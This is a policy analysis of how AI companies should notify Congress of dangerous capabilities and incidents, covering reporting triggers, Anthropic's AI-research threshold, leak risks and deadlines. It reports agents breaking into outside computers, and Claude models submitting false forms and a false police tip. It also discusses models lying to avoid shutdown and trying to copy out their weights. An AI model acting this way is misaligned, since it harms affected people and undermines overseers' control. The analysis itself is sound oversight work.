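Moran's 48-hour rule would apply only after a company had filed a report, so what Congress heard would depend on what companies had to report. The four views differ on this. Relying on publicity lets each company decide what to disclose. The White House has demanded reports of "incidents" without defining them. The state laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, while Moran's bill would require companies to report certain capabilities as well as events.

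### Why a capability is harder to define than an event

A dangerous capability is harder to establish than a break-in, which has a date and usually a victim, and which investigators can confirm afterward. Whether a test reveals a capability depends on how hard the testers try. A model that fails to break into a network in an hour may succeed with a full day, better software tools, or weaker safeguards. Two competent teams could test the same model in the same week, and only one might find anything to report.

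Analysts can also get different results from the same data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but acknowledged that much of the evidence, which Anthropic had redacted, had "multiple plausible interpretations". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If a law required a report once the pace of progress had doubled, some of these estimates would trigger the requirement and others would be well below the threshold.

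Capabilities also tend to rise gradually. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic of at least 1.5 times, then about 1.7 and then about 1.9, all within roughly six weeks. The last increase came from adding recent unreleased models to the data, so it partly reflected better information. None of these estimates marks the point at which useful progress became a danger Congress needed to know about.

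### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for handling catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that a company whose models help build their successors could advance faster than its staff or the government can follow.

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

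Doubling the pace of AI progress would take much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress comes from growth in computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, researchers' productivity must rise by roughly the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra guesses that the true figure is about ten, because good ideas also get harder to find. In this model, a company whose researchers had become three times as productive would still be below a threshold of doubled progress. A law that referred only to "acceleration" would let companies choose which of these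 quantities to measure.

Companies also have some discretion in judging whether they have reached a reporting threshold. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but a company required to report once the factor reached two could have used it to justify not reporting.

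METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic agreed in an amended securities filing. The company based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models.

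Informed people could therefore date the crossing anywhere from mid-July to November 10, and a seven-day deadline has little effect if its starting point can vary by almost four months.

### Three triggers applied to Anthropic's case

A law could require a report when a model has done harm, when it shows a behavior or capability on an official list, or when the company crosses a threshold in its own safety policy.

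| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness | Would it have covered Anthropic's November determination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Outsiders can often check the facts | The report comes too late to prevent the harm | No |
| Listed behavior or capability | The same list applies to every company | The wording may miss a new kind of danger | Probably not, under the AI Incident Reporting Act |
| Company's own threshold | The company has already said that crossing it matters | The company can change the threshold | Yes |

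**Harm done.** Anthropic would have had nothing to report under a harm trigger, because faster research had injured nobody. A harm trigger produces few false alarms, and a company can't avoid it by refusing to run tests. But if AI-accelerated research leads to harm, a later model will probably cause it, and by then Congress will no longer be able to do anything about the acceleration.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers evidence that a model designated by the Commerce Department, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. If the bill had been in force and the department had designated Anthropic's models, it would have covered such evidence about them.

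The words "has demonstrated" refer to something a model has already done, whereas Anthropic based its determination on what it expected. The clause also concerns a particular designated model, but Anthropic was describing its future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The company could have argued honestly that no covered model had demonstrated anything reportable.

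"When unprompted" is also unclear, because the bill does not define it and AI models normally act on instructions. If it means that nobody asked the model to do the work, it excludes most of the ways AI speeds up research. The drafters may have meant a model that takes up AI research on its own, which would be alarming but much less common, or one that works for days after a single general request.

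The clause is very broad in another respect, since AI can "materially accelerate" research long before it doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that its use of AI "has already been accelerating" its research. If Commerce read "unprompted" loosely and Anthropic believed the implications could be serious, the company would probably have had to report months before November. The November determination might then have counted as material new information, requiring a supplemental report, and the Secretary would have had 30 days to tell Congress. On a strict reading of "unprompted", though, Congress would have heard nothing under the bill.

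A better clause would drop "when unprompted", state which kind of acceleration matters, and cover what a developer expects as well as what it has observed. The Secretary could make some of these changes by regulation, because the bill lets the Secretary add to the list any "combination of circumstances" relating to serious harm.

Forecasts are easy to dispute and hard to audit, which is a drawback of requiring companies to report their expectations. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify in its filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. But benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, so if companies waited for confirmation, Congress might not hear until the faster research was well under way. A law could reasonably require companies to report their forecasts and explain the basis for them.

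**The company's own threshold.** If the law had required companies to report when they met a threshold in their own policies, Anthropic's determination would have qualified immediately. Like a President's finding, it was a decision with an identifiable date. Anthropic instead disclosed it in a prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that was not preparing to sell shares to the public would have had no prospectus to amend.

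The weakness of this trigger is that a company can change its policy. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as voluntary, and it put three new versions into effect between April 29 and July 8. Frequent revision is not evidence of bad faith in a field that changes this quickly. But if crossing a threshold created a legal duty, companies would have a reason to set thresholds higher or make them vaguer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, already expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. But Mowshowitz also expects companies to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold, even if technically it had not.

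California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks. A notification law could go further and require a company to tell legislators when it relaxes a threshold, with the old threshold still applying to reporting for a year. It could also require a report once the company can no longer rule out having crossed the threshold. Judging by the private risk report, Anthropic would have had to report by August under that rule.

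Even with these rules, a company's own thresholds would be a poor substitute for a common list, because a company with a vague policy might never cross any of them. They would work better as an addition to the list, to cover dangers that the company foresaw but Congress did not.

### Behavior that a test brings out

Moran's bill would not require companies to report certain behavior that appears only because testers set out to elicit it. The exclusion makes sense because testers often set up artificial situations to see whether a model will deceive them, and a company that had to report every deception might stop testing for it.

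The exclusion probably would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, because nobody had designed the test to make them escape or attack another company. The bill lists unauthorized access as reportable behavior, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in.

A harder case is a model that, in a test designed to tempt it, lies to avoid being shut down. The company must report this if the model would probably do the same in ordinary use, but the test may have been meant to find that out. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether it would, and the company would make the first judgment. It would be safer to require a brief report whenever the company could not explain why the behavior was unlikely outside the test.

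The exclusion applies only to the bill's clause on evading human control. If a model attacked a copy of a power grid's control system at testers' request and succeeded, the developer would still have to report the capability, provided it could pose serious risks. This is how a capability trigger should work, since tests are the main way to discover capabilities before anyone gets hurt.

Two other clauses are less clear. The one on AI research doesn't explicitly exclude tests, but the words "when unprompted" could exclude most of them, because a test usually begins with an instruction. The clause on model weights covers a model that tries to transfer them without permission "outside of a testing environment". This could mean moving the weights out of a test environment, or trying to move them while no test is under way. Only the first reading would cover a model that tried to copy itself out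 during a test.

### Reporting on a schedule

A law can avoid some of these problems by requiring reports at fixed intervals. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The framework would give Washington a closer view of that work while the Super Intelligence Force was shaping the government's relationship with developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

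ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), describes one possible reporting duty. Developers would file confidential quarterly disclosures on the automation of AI research and report material changes within four business days. The disclosures would focus on "auditable metrics" and on how well humans were overseeing the automated work. ARI identifies automated AI research as the capability most likely to make AI development "outrun any fixed standards review cycle".

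Such metrics could include the share of experiments that AI designs or the share of code changes that no human reviews. The government could then track a gradual rise without anyone having to decide which day it became dangerous. If Anthropic had filed its estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 in a common format, the trend would have been obvious well before the company announced that it had met its threshold.

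But those estimates came within about six weeks, so a quarterly report could have missed most of the change. The four-day rule is meant to address this, but somebody would still have to define "material". ARI describes the aim as "federal visibility", which does not necessarily include Congress. A notification law could send the relevant committees a short version of each disclosure, and a few documents a quarter would not overwhelm them.

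### Too many notices

A broad trigger could produce far more notices than legislators can read. Moran's bill sets a minimum level of seriousness in its clauses on cyberattacks, AI research and weapons, but not in its clause on evading human control. That clause covers any behavior suggesting that a model is trying to get around safeguards or gain unauthorized access, which could include a coding assistant trying to open a file it has no permission to read. If a company's agents performed ten million tasks a day and one in 100,000 involved such an attempt, the company would have 100 reportable events a day.

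The bill also encourages companies to report too much. A company that stays silent risks a large fine, while filing a report carries little legal risk because of the use restriction. A careful lawyer would advise the company to report anything doubtful. If Congress corrected the bill's apparent drafting mistake so that the ten leaders heard about every report, they would also receive these doubtful ones.

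The bill would partly address this by requiring the Secretary to write rules that minimize ambiguity, duplication and "undue reporting burden". The rules could set a minimum level of seriousness, as Congress did in 2019 when it limited notices of military cyber operations to those with medium or high risk. They could also adopt Arnold and Llerena's suggestion of combining less urgent events into periodic reports. Legislators would then receive individual notices only of events that were severe or of a new kind, along with a count of the rest. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different kinds of information to different agencies, such as information about biological risks to biosecurity officials. This would spread the work and get each report to someone who understands it.

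Each of these filters could hide something important, as the patchy reporting of the SolarWinds breach showed. Too much reporting is easier to correct than too little. An agency that receives thousands of trivial reports will notice and can narrow the rules, but it may never learn about something that nobody reported.

### Too little testing

A company that must report the dangerous capabilities it knows about has a reason not to look for them. Moran's bill would require developers to report these capabilities but not to test for them. Public evidence that an AI company has skipped a test for this reason is hard to find, partly because a skipped test leaves no results to leak. Companies also have good reasons to test, since they want to know what they are selling and many have promised to check for certain dangers.

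It would be easier for a company to test less thoroughly than to stop testing. It could give the model fewer attempts or weaker tools, or keep using tests that no longer reveal much. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models already score too high for the tests to show further improvement. A company could run such tests in good faith and learn little. The post also mentions that Anthropic had not noticed an 11-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use, and a reporting deadline can't help with a problem the company hasn't discovered.

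If the law adopted an evidence-based standard like the FRONTIER Act's, a company with alarming results could not avoid reporting them by declining to interpret them. But the standard would not cover companies that had never produced such results. To cover them, the law would have to require tests at fixed points, such as before a company starts using a model internally and again before release. It would also have to set a minimum level of effort for those tests, and make the company report how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. Independent evaluators, which several pending bills would require in some form, could check whether the effort was serious.

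Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share the results of their safety evaluations in general, as well as evidence of dangerous capabilities. This gives a company less reason to avoid tests that might find a dangerous capability, because it has to file a report whatever the test shows. They also propose that developers receive safety information from others only if they contribute their own. That might persuade a company that is behind its rivals, but the company with the most advanced model could have the least to gain from the exchange and the most to report.

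Congress could also require each company to list the serious dangers it had not tested for and explain why. A senator who learned that a developer had never tested whether its new model could attack a power grid could then question the company about it. To hide the omission, the company would have to claim falsely that it had run the test, which would be harder to defend than saying nothing.

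## Whether legislators can be told without the secret spreading

The more a company has to report, the more damage a leak could do. Presidents have cited the risk of leaks as a reason to tell Congress late, and AI companies could make the same argument. The strength of that argument depends on what the notice contains and how well legislators have kept secrets before.

### What needs protecting

A report on a dangerous capability could contain at least five kinds of sensitive information:

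| Information | Who could misuse it | When it stops being sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| How a model carried out an attack, or how to make it do so | Criminals and hostile governments | When someone fixes the flaws it used; for weapons knowledge, perhaps never |
| Research results, such as a faster way to train models | Rival developers | When rivals work them out for themselves |
| Other trade secrets, such as costs and customers | Competitors | Often after several years |
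| Results of government tests on classified systems | Foreign intelligence agencies | When agencies repair the systems |
| News that would move share prices | Anyone who trades on it | When the company announces it |

The bare fact that a model has some ability is usually less sensitive, and companies often publish it themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It can still help a rival by showing that the ability is possible and therefore worth trying to build.

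Legislators and staff who are told about a dangerous capability could trade on the information. Google and Microsoft are publicly traded, and Anthropic has filed to go public. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that the ban on insider trading applies to members of Congress and their staff. A notification law could go further and bar recipients from trading shares in affected companies until the information is public.

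### The argument for telling only a few

The argument for narrow notice is that the government should tell as few legislators as possible, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely and a leak could do grave harm.

Evans and Novak (1986) objected in *Congress Is Crippling the CIA* that 31 members of the intelligence committees and more than 60 staff heard about proposed covert operations. Representative Michael DeWine told Evans and Novak that any one of these people could stop an operation: "All they need to do is call a reporter." The article also reported that allies were sharing less intelligence, although the allies were worried about leaks from Washington in general.

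The first premise is arithmetically true, but the size of the effect depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If nobody else knew, the risk of a leak would be about 0.8% after telling eight leaders, or about 8.7% after telling 31 members and 60 staff. But if 500 people at a company and several agencies already knew, the risk would be about 39.4% before anyone told Congress. Telling the eight leaders would raise it to about 39.8%, and telling the larger group would raise it to about 44.6%.

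In practice, some people are more likely to leak than others. Members of Congress have political motives and easy access to reporters, but so do officials who have lost an argument inside the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, the members who negotiated the 1991 covert action law expected a President who notified only eight congressional leaders to restrict knowledge within the executive branch just as tightly. An AI law could require a company that wanted to notify only a few legislators to report how many of its employees and contractors had seen the information.

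Whether the second premise is true depends on what leaks. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the government can also reduce the harm by giving legislators less detail.

### Operations that Presidents kept from Congress

The Iran hostage crisis probably provides the best argument for keeping a secret from legislators. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, six Americans escaped and took refuge with Canadian diplomats. *The Agency and the Hill*, Snider's 2008 history of the CIA's relations with Congress, describes how a CIA team posing as a Hollywood film crew brought them disguises and passports. The six Americans flew out on January 28, 1980.

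The attempt to rescue the hostages still in the embassy failed that April. CIA operatives had spent months scouting the building and buying trucks, and the agency had secretly landed a light plane in the desert to test the soil where refueling aircraft would land. The Carter administration told no congressional committee about either operation until it was over. Stansfield Turner, the CIA director, later wrote that the intelligence committees "were not happy, but were understanding".

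A leak of either plan could have killed people, so the second premise clearly held. The first was never tested, and nobody can know whether the committees would have kept the secret. Both operations ended within six months, after which Turner could brief the committees. A dangerous AI capability has no such end, so waiting until it was safe to tell Congress could mean waiting for as long as anyone used the model.

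President Reagan's arms sales to Iran went on for longer. His administration kept them from Congress, but a Lebanese magazine exposed them in November 1986.

Leaks also occurred before US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. ABC News reported that the Gang of Eight had not been briefed before the strike (*Republicans largely back Trump on Venezuela action, Democrats decry it as unjustified*, The Pulse of NH). President Trump explained that "Congress has a tendency to leak" (Michigan Public, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio also predicted a leak, but said the main reason for not telling Congress was operational security.

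In the same interview, Rubio thanked news organizations that had learned of the raid in advance and held the story. Newsday (2026) cites a report that they included *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Since the administration had not told Congress, the information presumably came from outside Congress, most likely from the executive branch. Rubio later gave a second explanation to Senator Chris Coons, who had pointed out that US forces rehearsed the raid for months. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was ‘trigger-based operation’* reports him saying that the raid depended on several conditions being met at an exact moment. That is a reason to be unsure of the date, but it doesn't explain why eight leaders could not be told that a plan existed.

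### Leaks from Congress

Congress has leaked secrets. In November 1975 CIA director William Colby acknowledged to a closed session of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States was arming two factions in Angola. Snider recounts that the testimony reached *The New York Times* the next day, although the press had already reported parts of the story. Within three months Congress had banned spending on the operation, the first time it had ended a covert action this way. Whether that was grave harm or Congress doing its job depends on whether one supported the operation.

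Early in 1976 someone leaked the final report of the Pike Committee, which had investigated the intelligence agencies for the House, to the journalist Daniel Schorr. The report discussed three covert action programs that the CIA had wanted left out. The Church Committee, which ran the Senate's parallel investigation, presented the matter of its report on assassination plots to a secret session of the full Senate, met no disapproval, and published the report over the Ford administration's objections.

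The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2017) notes that both houses have rules for disclosing classified material held by their intelligence committees. A committee votes to disclose, the President has five days to object, and the full chamber can then decide. A member who thinks the public should know about a danger therefore has a lawful but slow alternative to leaking.

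The next large dispute came in 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Is Accused of CIA Leaks*, CIA director William Casey accused the Senate Intelligence Committee of compromising secrets, and its vice chairman, Patrick Leahy, replied that the leaks came from the Reagan administration. Leahy left the committee in January 1987 and later acknowledged that he had let a reporter see an unclassified draft of its report on the Iran affair.

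In September 1988 House Speaker Jim Wright told reporters about CIA testimony that the agency had tried to provoke Nicaragua's government into overreacting. An index to the *Congressional Record* on GovInfo lists remarks about the disclosure in both chambers, and those in the House continued into October. The Speaker belongs to the Gang of Eight, so limiting notice to that group would not necessarily have prevented the disclosure.

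Keeping the audience small didn't prevent another leak either. The CIA's 1997 study *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers*, by Snider, describes repeated briefings in 1987 for a few congressmen who wanted sanctions on Toshiba, which had sold the Soviet Union technology for making submarines quieter. The most damaging information soon appeared in the press, and some newspapers profiled the CIA's main briefer.

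Yet the same study found that intelligence agencies gave Congress "high marks" for protecting secrets. Apart from a few well-known and somewhat dated examples, none of the agency staff Snider interviewed could name a case where members or their aides had compromised intelligence. None thought the problem serious enough to justify sharing less. This is good evidence because the agencies had the most to lose from leaks. It is limited, though, because Snider had worked for the Senate committee, the agencies depended on Congress for money, and the interviews are almost 30 years old.

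Most of the known disclosures came during bitter policy fights. AI now provokes such fights, so the quiet record of the mid-1990s may understate the risk. A member who wanted to ban advanced AI, or to stop a ban, could be strongly tempted to leak a confidential notice.

### Leaks from the executive branch

Comparing leaks from Congress with leaks from the executive branch doesn't support excluding Congress. Engelberg (1986), in *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches*, reported a speech in which Dave Durenberger, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, blamed leaks largely on executive officials. One of his examples was a newspaper column that quoted a classified CIA report on how hard it was to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying arms treaties. Durenberger thought the leak served one side of a dispute within the administration. The columnists, Evans and Novak, accused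 Congress later that year of leaking too much.

Durenberger was defending his own committee, but he was also criticizing a President of his own party, and other evidence supports him. *Plugging the Torrent of Secrets*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, noted that the administration had dismissed two of its appointees, at the State Department and the Pentagon, after identifying them as sources of leaks. *Administration Security Leaks Criticized*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Durenberger's committee required its staff to speak to reporters on the record or refer them to a press officer, and that he knew of no similar rule in the executive branch.

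No reliable count of leaks from either branch seems to exist, because investigators rarely identify the source. Engelberg reported that the FBI generally disliked such cases, since they seldom led to arrests and sometimes implicated senior officials. Still, the record gives little reason to trust hundreds of officials with a secret but not a few dozen legislators.

### What members can say without prosecution

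The Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress, unlike other recipients, from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in a debate or hearing. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected that act, but not private arrangements to publish the papers. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), it held that the clause also doesn't cover press releases and newsletters. The clause would therefore give a member less protection for secretly passing an attack method to a reporter than for reading it aloud in the Senate.

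For AI, the immunity means a criminal penalty for disclosure cannot be the main safeguard. Each house can still punish its own members, and voters can remove them. Snider's CIA study describes the risk of criticism from colleagues and of losing an election as a strong restraint on most members. But nobody can withdraw an attack method once it is in the public record, so it makes sense not to give members the method at all.

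The immunity also has a benefit, since a member could warn the public without going to prison if officials wrongly kept a serious danger quiet. Senator Warner's public remark in June about Mythos and classified systems described a test result without giving any method. But the dispute over what he meant suggests that a short public version can leave out an important qualification.

### What Anthropic redacted

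The most useful evidence about AI may also be the most sensitive. METR had what it called unprecedented access for its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it had access to, which included data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks,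 which legislators would need to judge whether the acceleration was likely to continue.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. If the worry is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing ways to speed it up would make matters worse. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something merely embarrassing, and a reader of the public version could not tell the difference. As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated permission to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

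This problem is worse for some subjects than for others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. Except where the report noted otherwise, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. Companies may find it easier to be open about control over their models than about the speed of their research, although two assessments are too few to be sure.

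Some information can also stay private without a good security reason. For example, Anthropic acknowledged only in the private version of its August risk report that the speed-up might already exceed a factor of two. Disclosing this would not have helped a rival learn how to train a model, but it was what a legislator most needed to know. A confidential notice could have included it at almost no risk.

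Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. This might work, but a committee would first need to decide where to keep the report and who could read it.

### Giving the fact to many and the method to few

Sending a full report to Commerce and a short notice to members would already separate the method from the fact. A tiered notice would go further by adding a middle level of detail for leaders, much as the covert action law lets eight leaders see more than other committee members. It could look like this:

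| Recipients | What they would receive | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| All members of the designated committees | The kind of danger, the date of discovery, whether it continues, and how certain the company is | The notice contains no method |
| Party and committee leaders, with a few cleared staff | The evidence behind the conclusion, including sensitive research results | They read it in a secure room, and a log records who saw it |
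| Technical staff at CAISI or the NSA | The method of attack | Only people who need it to test or repair something may see it |

The company would have an incentive to put too much in the bottom tiers. To limit this, the law could copy METR's arrangement and require the company to tell every recipient what kind of information it had withheld and whether the conclusion depended on it. Members could then ask an agency to check the withheld evidence.

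Congress already has much of what it needs to receive secrets safely. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes security offices in both houses, secure storage and procedures for recording who receives classified documents. Members have access by virtue of their office, without a security clearance, but their staff need one. Each representative may have only two cleared personal aides, and neither may see the most tightly controlled intelligence. The House, unlike the Senate, requires its members to swear not to disclose classified information.

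These arrangements have two weaknesses for AI. First, some of the committees that would receive notice under the AI Incident Reporting Act, such as House Science, have much less experience keeping secrets than the intelligence committees. They could use the intelligence committees' rooms or those of the House and Senate security offices. Second, the rules mostly protect classified information, and a company's report may not be classified. The government could perhaps classify a report once it controlled the report, but hospitals and power companies might then not be able to learn what they need to defend themselves. A separate category for AI reports would be better, with its own oath for staff and penalties for those who disclose the reports.

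The Freedom of Information Act applies to agencies but not to Congress, so a notice sent only to a committee would need no exemption. A report sent to the Commerce Department would already have some protection for trade secrets, but an explicit exemption, like the one in the AI Incident Reporting Act, would spare the company from relying on an official's judgment.

The last safeguard is to release the information to the full committees later. Under the covert action law, a President can keep renewing a restriction every 180 days. An AI law could instead tie release to the reason for secrecy, so that all committee members could read about an attack once the affected companies had fixed the flaws. For research results, it could set a deadline for release, because rivals would probably reach similar results before long.

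The law should also specify what leaders may tell their colleagues in the meantime. FAS's *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* cites a Congressional Research Service finding that arguably no statute stops the leaders of the intelligence committees from sharing restricted briefings with their own members. Some have done so, but many have treated the custom of silence as a binding rule.

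## How soon legislators need to know

Even a secure report is of little use if it arrives after the decisions it could have influenced. The delay before legislators hear of an incident is the time it takes for the company to detect it, for the company to report it to the government, and for someone to tell legislators. A legal deadline can shorten the last two steps but has much less effect on detection, which accounted for most of the delay in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

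### Anthropic's October disclosures

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes several cases in which its models submitted forms or worked around restrictions on real websites. The company said it had briefed the White House and notified every agency involved.

In one case, the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered them in late September and told the State Department on October 8 (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

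The other was the false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on the department's website on July 18, claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this on September 28 and told the police on October 7. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and that no investigator had received it.

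| Incident | Time until Anthropic detected it | Further time until it told those affected | Further time until it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip, July 18 | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| First visa application, May | 4 to 5 months | 1 to 2½ weeks | 1 day |
| Other 19 visa applications, August | 3 to 9 weeks | 1 to 2½ weeks | 1 day |
| Earliest of the break-ins disclosed in July | About 3 months | 3 days | 3 days |

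The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Detection took 72 of the 81 days before they heard, and reporting took the other nine. A 15-day reporting deadline like California's would therefore have saved no time. A seven-day deadline would have saved two days, a 72-hour deadline six, and even a 24-hour deadline only eight.

Slow detection did more damage than slow reporting. If Anthropic had noticed the first visa application in May, it might have prevented the 19 in August. By the time it discovered them, the activity had stopped, so a faster report could not have prevented any of them.

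A law could shorten this part of the delay by requiring companies to check their records. If the developer had been required to review the logs of any agent with internet access within 14 days and report what it found within seven more, it would have reported the false tip by August 8, 60 days earlier than it did.

The review might not have found the tip. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and missed an incident from January because the search had left out some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. Nobody could read that many by hand, so anyone legally required to review logs would have to rely largely on software, and an auditor would have to test whether that software worked.

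The October cases are useful for measuring delay, but they were not emergencies. Anthropic considered them much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July, and senators did not need to know about a tip in a spam folder within two days.

### The deadlines compared

Existing laws and pending bills set very different deadlines, and several set none for telling legislators.

| Law or bill | Report to an agency or the public | Notice to legislators |
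|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days after the developer knows or reasonably believes that something reportable has occurred; sooner if urgent | 48 hours after an urgent report arrives; 30 days after a supplemental one |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | 72 hours after the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief | Yearly totals; 3 days after an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days after the company learns of the incident | A report on each emergency order, with no deadline |
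| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly totals |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Yearly reports |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | None required |
| Covert action | Not applicable | Before the action begins, or else "in a timely fashion" |
| Sensitive military cyber operations | Not applicable | 48 hours after the operation |
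| Major breaches of federal computer systems | Not applicable | 7 days after there is a reasonable basis to conclude that one occurred |
| Securities rule | 4 business days after the company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material | None required |

The number of days in a deadline can be misleading. Under the securities rule, which Merken and Scarcella describe, four business days usually means six calendar days. More importantly, the period begins only when the company decides that the incident matters to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission tells companies to decide without unreasonable delay, but a company that spends three weeks investigating can still argue that it met the deadline.

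The AI Incident Reporting Act, Representative Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the only AI bill in the table that sets a deadline for both steps in an urgent case. The company has seven days to report, and the Secretary of Commerce then has 48 hours to tell congressional leaders, so the longest lawful delay is nine days. If the Secretary set the company's shorter deadline for urgent reports at 24 hours, leaders would hear within three days.

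Nine days could be longer than the incident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents broke into outside computers over five days on their way into Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI had understood this on the first day, congressional leaders might lawfully not have heard about the break-ins until four days after they ended. That delay would matter a great deal to Hugging Face and federal cybersecurity staff, who could have acted during those five days, but less to the Speaker of the House, who could not have stopped the attack.

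The nine days also begin only when the company knows or reasonably believes that something has happened. The bill does not limit how long that can take. The false tip in the Philadelphia case almost certainly would not have counted as an urgent reportable event. Even if it had, leaders could have heard as late as October 7, the same day as the police.

### Iran-Contra and the meaning of "timely"

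The Reagan administration's arms sales to Iran show what can happen when a law requires timely notice but sets no deadline. The 1980 Act allowed later notice "in a timely fashion", and the Congressional Research Service concluded that Congress appeared to intend only a short period of extra secrecy around the start of an operation.

On January 17, 1986, President Reagan signed a finding that authorized arms sales to Iran, partly to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. In it, he directed CIA director William Casey not to report the finding to Congress until told to. The accompanying memo proposed stopping the sales if the first 1,000 missiles did not lead to the release of all the hostages. The United States delivered those missiles in February, but the kidnappers released nobody. The administration continued the sales and still did not tell Congress.

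One hostage went free in July, but kidnappers seized three more Americans in September and October. Reagan still had not told the intelligence committees when a Lebanese magazine exposed the sales on November 3, 290 days after he signed the finding.

At any point in those nine and a half months, an official could have argued that telling Congress would endanger the hostages. The argument was serious, since lives were at stake. But there were always more hostages to free, so officials could have used it to put off telling the committees indefinitely. The Justice Department's December opinion then defended the whole delay.

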